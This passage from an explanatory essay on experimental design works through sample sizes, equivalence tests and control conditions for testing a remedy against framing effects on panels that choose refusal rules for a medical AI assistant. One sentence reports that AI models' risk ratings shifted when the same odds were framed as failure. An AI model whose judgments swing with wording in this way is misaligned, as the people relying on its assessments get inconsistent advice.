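| Both figures printed | 24% | 10 points | 0.24 − 0.10² = 0.23 |

The remedy effect is again 10 points. Its standard error is √((0.26 + 0.23)/*n*), or 0.7/√*n*, where *n* is now the number of people in each arm (with or without the remedy). So

*n* = 0.49 × (2.8 / 0.10)² = 384

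The test needs 768 people instead of 3,136, about a quarter as many.

This saving depends on three assumptions that List sets out: everyone stays for both readings, nothing else changes their votes in the meantime, and the first reading doesn't affect the second vote. Waiting longer between readings makes the last assumption more plausible and the other two less so. Giving half the participants each wording first helps with general changes over time, but it doesn't stop the first brief from influencing the second vote.

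List's example of that influence is an experiment in which people judged a car salesman who hid a fault that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 to repair. Of those who read only about the $250 repair, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who judged both versions. Reading about the $1,000 repair apparently made the lie about the $250 repair seem milder.

For framing, carry-over can cancel the whole reduction in sample size. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem, the net shift was 32 points in first answers but 14 across both answers. If carry-over shrank the panel's shifts in the same proportion, the remedy effect would fall from 10 points to about 4.4. Detecting this smaller effect would take roughly 2,000 people per arm, or 4,000 in all, more than the design with separate groups needs. The estimate would also be wrong for a panel that reads only one brief.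 The 768-person version therefore makes sense only if a pilot shows that people respond to the second brief about as strongly as people who read that brief first.

### Showing that little of the shift remains

A significant remedy effect shows that the remedy helps, but not that the remaining shift is small enough to ignore. A non-significant remaining shift doesn't show that either, because the sample may have been too small to detect a larger shift. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

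An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer assumes that the remaining shift is at least 5 points in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities. She does this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the remaining shift lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. With 784 people per cell, that interval extends about 4.2 points on either side of the estimate. Even if the remedy had eliminated the shift, the estimate would be close enough to zero to pass only about a quarter of the time.

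Lakens gives the required sample per cell as

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the limit in standard deviations, so a limit of 5 points with a standard deviation of 50 gives 0.1. *z*₁ is 1.645 because each of the two tests allows a 5% error in one direction. *z*₂ is 1.282 because an 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance of failure, with 10% at each end of the range. The result is 2 × 2.927² / 0.01, or about 1,713 people in each of the two cells with the remedy.

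Drug regulators use a stricter version. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% interval to lie within the limits, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the sample to about 2,100 per cell. The stricter version is easy to defend for a panel deciding how a medical assistant treats patients, and its single interval shows both whether a shift remains and whether it could matter.

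| 95% interval for the remaining shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3 to 3 points | Any remaining shift is within the limit |
| 1 to 4 points | A shift remains, but it is within the limit |
| 2 to 11 points | A shift remains and may be too large |
| −4 to 8 points | The test is inconclusive |

All these sample sizes assume that the true remaining shift is zero. If it is 2 points, the estimate tends to fall closer to the upper limit, and the sample needed for the 90% interval doubles to about 3,400 per cell. A developer who expects a good but imperfect remedy should plan for the larger sample.

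She can make the two cells without the remedy smaller, because they are needed only to test the remedy effect, while the two with the remedy contribute to both tests. With 1,713 people in each cell that has the remedy, about 510 in each of the others is enough to detect a 10-point remedy effect. The total is then about 4,450, compared with 6,852 for four equal cells.

### Remedies that succeed for the wrong reason

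A remedy can remove the net shift by driving nearly everyone to the same rule, or by making the brief so long or confusing that people stop reading and vote on a hunch. In both cases the panel would pass an equivalence test, but the developer would be worse off than before.

Goldin and Reck describe a change that helps with the first of these failures, a "decision quality instrument", which alters how easily people follow a frame without altering what they prefer. The developer wants a remedy that does this, and she can use her four vote shares as a check. If the wording pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, then without the remedy 40% always choose Rule A, 40% always choose Rule B and 20% follow the wording. A remedy that only stops people from following the wording doesn't change the choices of the other 80%. With the remedy, support for Rule A should therefore stay between 40%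 and 60% in both briefs, as it does in the invented results (55% and 45%).

If support with the remedy were 96% and 94%, the net shift would be only 2 points, but at least 34 of every 100 people would have switched from always choosing Rule B to choosing Rule A. Printing a second figure that readers could have worked out for themselves gives them no obvious reason to switch. Chance or people reacting against the wording can push a share slightly outside the range, but a result like this would be a clear warning.

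The check doesn't detect when panel members have stopped reading. If they all vote by coin toss, support is 50% under both wordings, which is well within the range.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they try to show that a new drug works as well as an old one. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, notes that two treatments also look alike if neither works in the trial. It uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. The European Medicines Agency adds that sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments, which hurts researchers trying to show a difference but helps those trying to show similarity. The agency recommends a third group on a placebo where ethics permit, because a trial that can't distinguish the old drug from a placebo can't show much about the new one.

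For the panel, the counterpart is a group whose brief contains a relevant change. In this brief, Rule A answers only 600 of 1,000 legitimate requests, and everything else stays the same, including the number of dangerous requests it stops. Rule A is now clearly worse than before, so some of its supporters should abandon it, but those who care mainly about overdoses may have good reason to accept 400 refusals. The right comparison is therefore between people who read this brief with the remedy and people who read it without the remedy.

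| | Support at 900 answered | Support at 600 answered | Response to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Remedy that works | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Remedy that stops people reading | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

(Each figure averages the "answers" and "refuses" wordings.)

The developer could require in advance that the remedy preserve more than half of the response, which means ruling out a loss of 15 points or more. For an 80% chance of doing so when the remedy does no harm, the standard error must be 15/2.8, or about 5.4 points. The four main cells already supply 1,568 votes with the remedy and 1,568 without it on the original facts. Only the changed brief needs new readers, and 196 with the remedy and 196 without are enough:

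√(0.5/196 + 0.5/1,568) = 0.054

Adding 392 people to a test of 3,136 is a modest price for knowing whether the panel still reads the brief.

A harsher version would make Rule A refuse more legitimate requests than Rule B without stopping any more dangerous ones. Nobody who accepted the figures would then have a reason to choose Rule A, so every vote for it would probably be a mistake. This version would be good at detecting people who ignored the brief entirely. But even a careless reader might notice such a lopsided comparison, so the 600-request version is better at detecting people who were only partly paying attention.

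Passing this control still wouldn't show that members had reconsidered their choice, which requires the delayed tests with new cases.

### A panel of ten experts

Real expert panels are small. If ten experts each read one brief, five for each wording, each vote changes its group's share by 20 percentage points. Under the standard exact test for small groups, only a gap of at least 80 points is significant. A true 20-point shift would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

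The panel can supply more votes if each expert reads many briefs on different pairs of rules. Ten experts reading 40 briefs each would cast 400 votes in total. For every brief, five randomly chosen experts get the positive wording for one rule and the other five get the negative wording. Each expert gets half of the briefs in each wording and never reads the same choice twice.

The analysis can't treat those 400 votes as if they came from 400 people. Some experts may be more sensitive to wording than others, and some briefs may be easier to slant. According to *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, ignoring one of these sources of variation can seriously bias the test. Statisticians handle this by treating both the experts and the briefs as random effects, meaning as samples from larger populations of experts and briefs. For a balanced design with votes near one half, the standard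 error of the average net shift is roughly

√(*s*ₑ²/*E* + *s*ᵦ²/*B* + 1/(*E* × *B*))

where *E* is the number of experts, *B* is the number of briefs, and *s*ₑ and *s*ᵦ are the standard deviations of the net shift across experts and across briefs. If both are 10 points, ten experts and 40 briefs give

√(0.01/10 + 0.01/40 + 1/400) = 0.061

Multiplying by 2.8 shows that the panel could detect a net shift of about 17 points. (With only ten experts this is somewhat optimistic, because the developer also has to estimate how much they differ.)

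Adding briefs shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Even with thousands of briefs, the standard error would stay above 3.2 points, so a test with ten experts can't reliably detect an average shift of less than about 9 points among experts in general. If the developer cares only about these ten people, perhaps because they form a standing panel, she can treat them as fixed and drop the first term. Adding briefs then keeps improving the estimate, but the result no longer applies to anyone who joins the panel later.

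Conversely, a test with three thousand readers and a single brief can establish how the wording affects the vote on Rule A, but it provides little information about other pairs of rules. If net shifts vary across briefs with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 20, one brief could easily have a shift of 5 or 35. The effect may also depend on the numbers in the brief. When Zhang and colleagues stated the odds as a chance of failure, AI models' risk ratings rose by 0.54 points on a five-point scale if success had a 20% chance, but by only 0.11 points if it had an 80% chance. A remedy for general use should therefore be tested on several briefs with different figures.

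Ten experts are even less able to test a remedy. Detecting a 10-point remedy effect takes the same 3,136 votes as before, or about 314 briefs per expert, even if all experts and all briefs are equally sensitive. At five minutes a brief, each expert would have to read for about 26 hours.

It also assumes that an expert can switch between briefs with and without the remedy. Someone who has seen "answers 900 and refuses 100" a few times may start doing the subtraction herself when she sees only one figure, which would make her less sensitive to wording in the untreated briefs too. The developer can avoid this by giving the remedy to five experts and withholding it from the other five. But if sensitivity to wording has a standard deviation of 10 points between experts, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, however many briefs each expert reads.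 The panel could then reliably detect only a remedy effect of about 18 points or more, and a remedy that halves a 20-point shift has an effect of only 10.

The developer could recruit experts from outside the panel, but she needs 3,136 people, and even Schwitzgebel and Cushman's large sample was less than half that size. Otherwise she would have to test the remedy on ordinary readers and assume that it works equally well on experts. She could partly check that assumption by giving the panel 40 briefs with the remedy to see whether a shift of 17 points or more remains.
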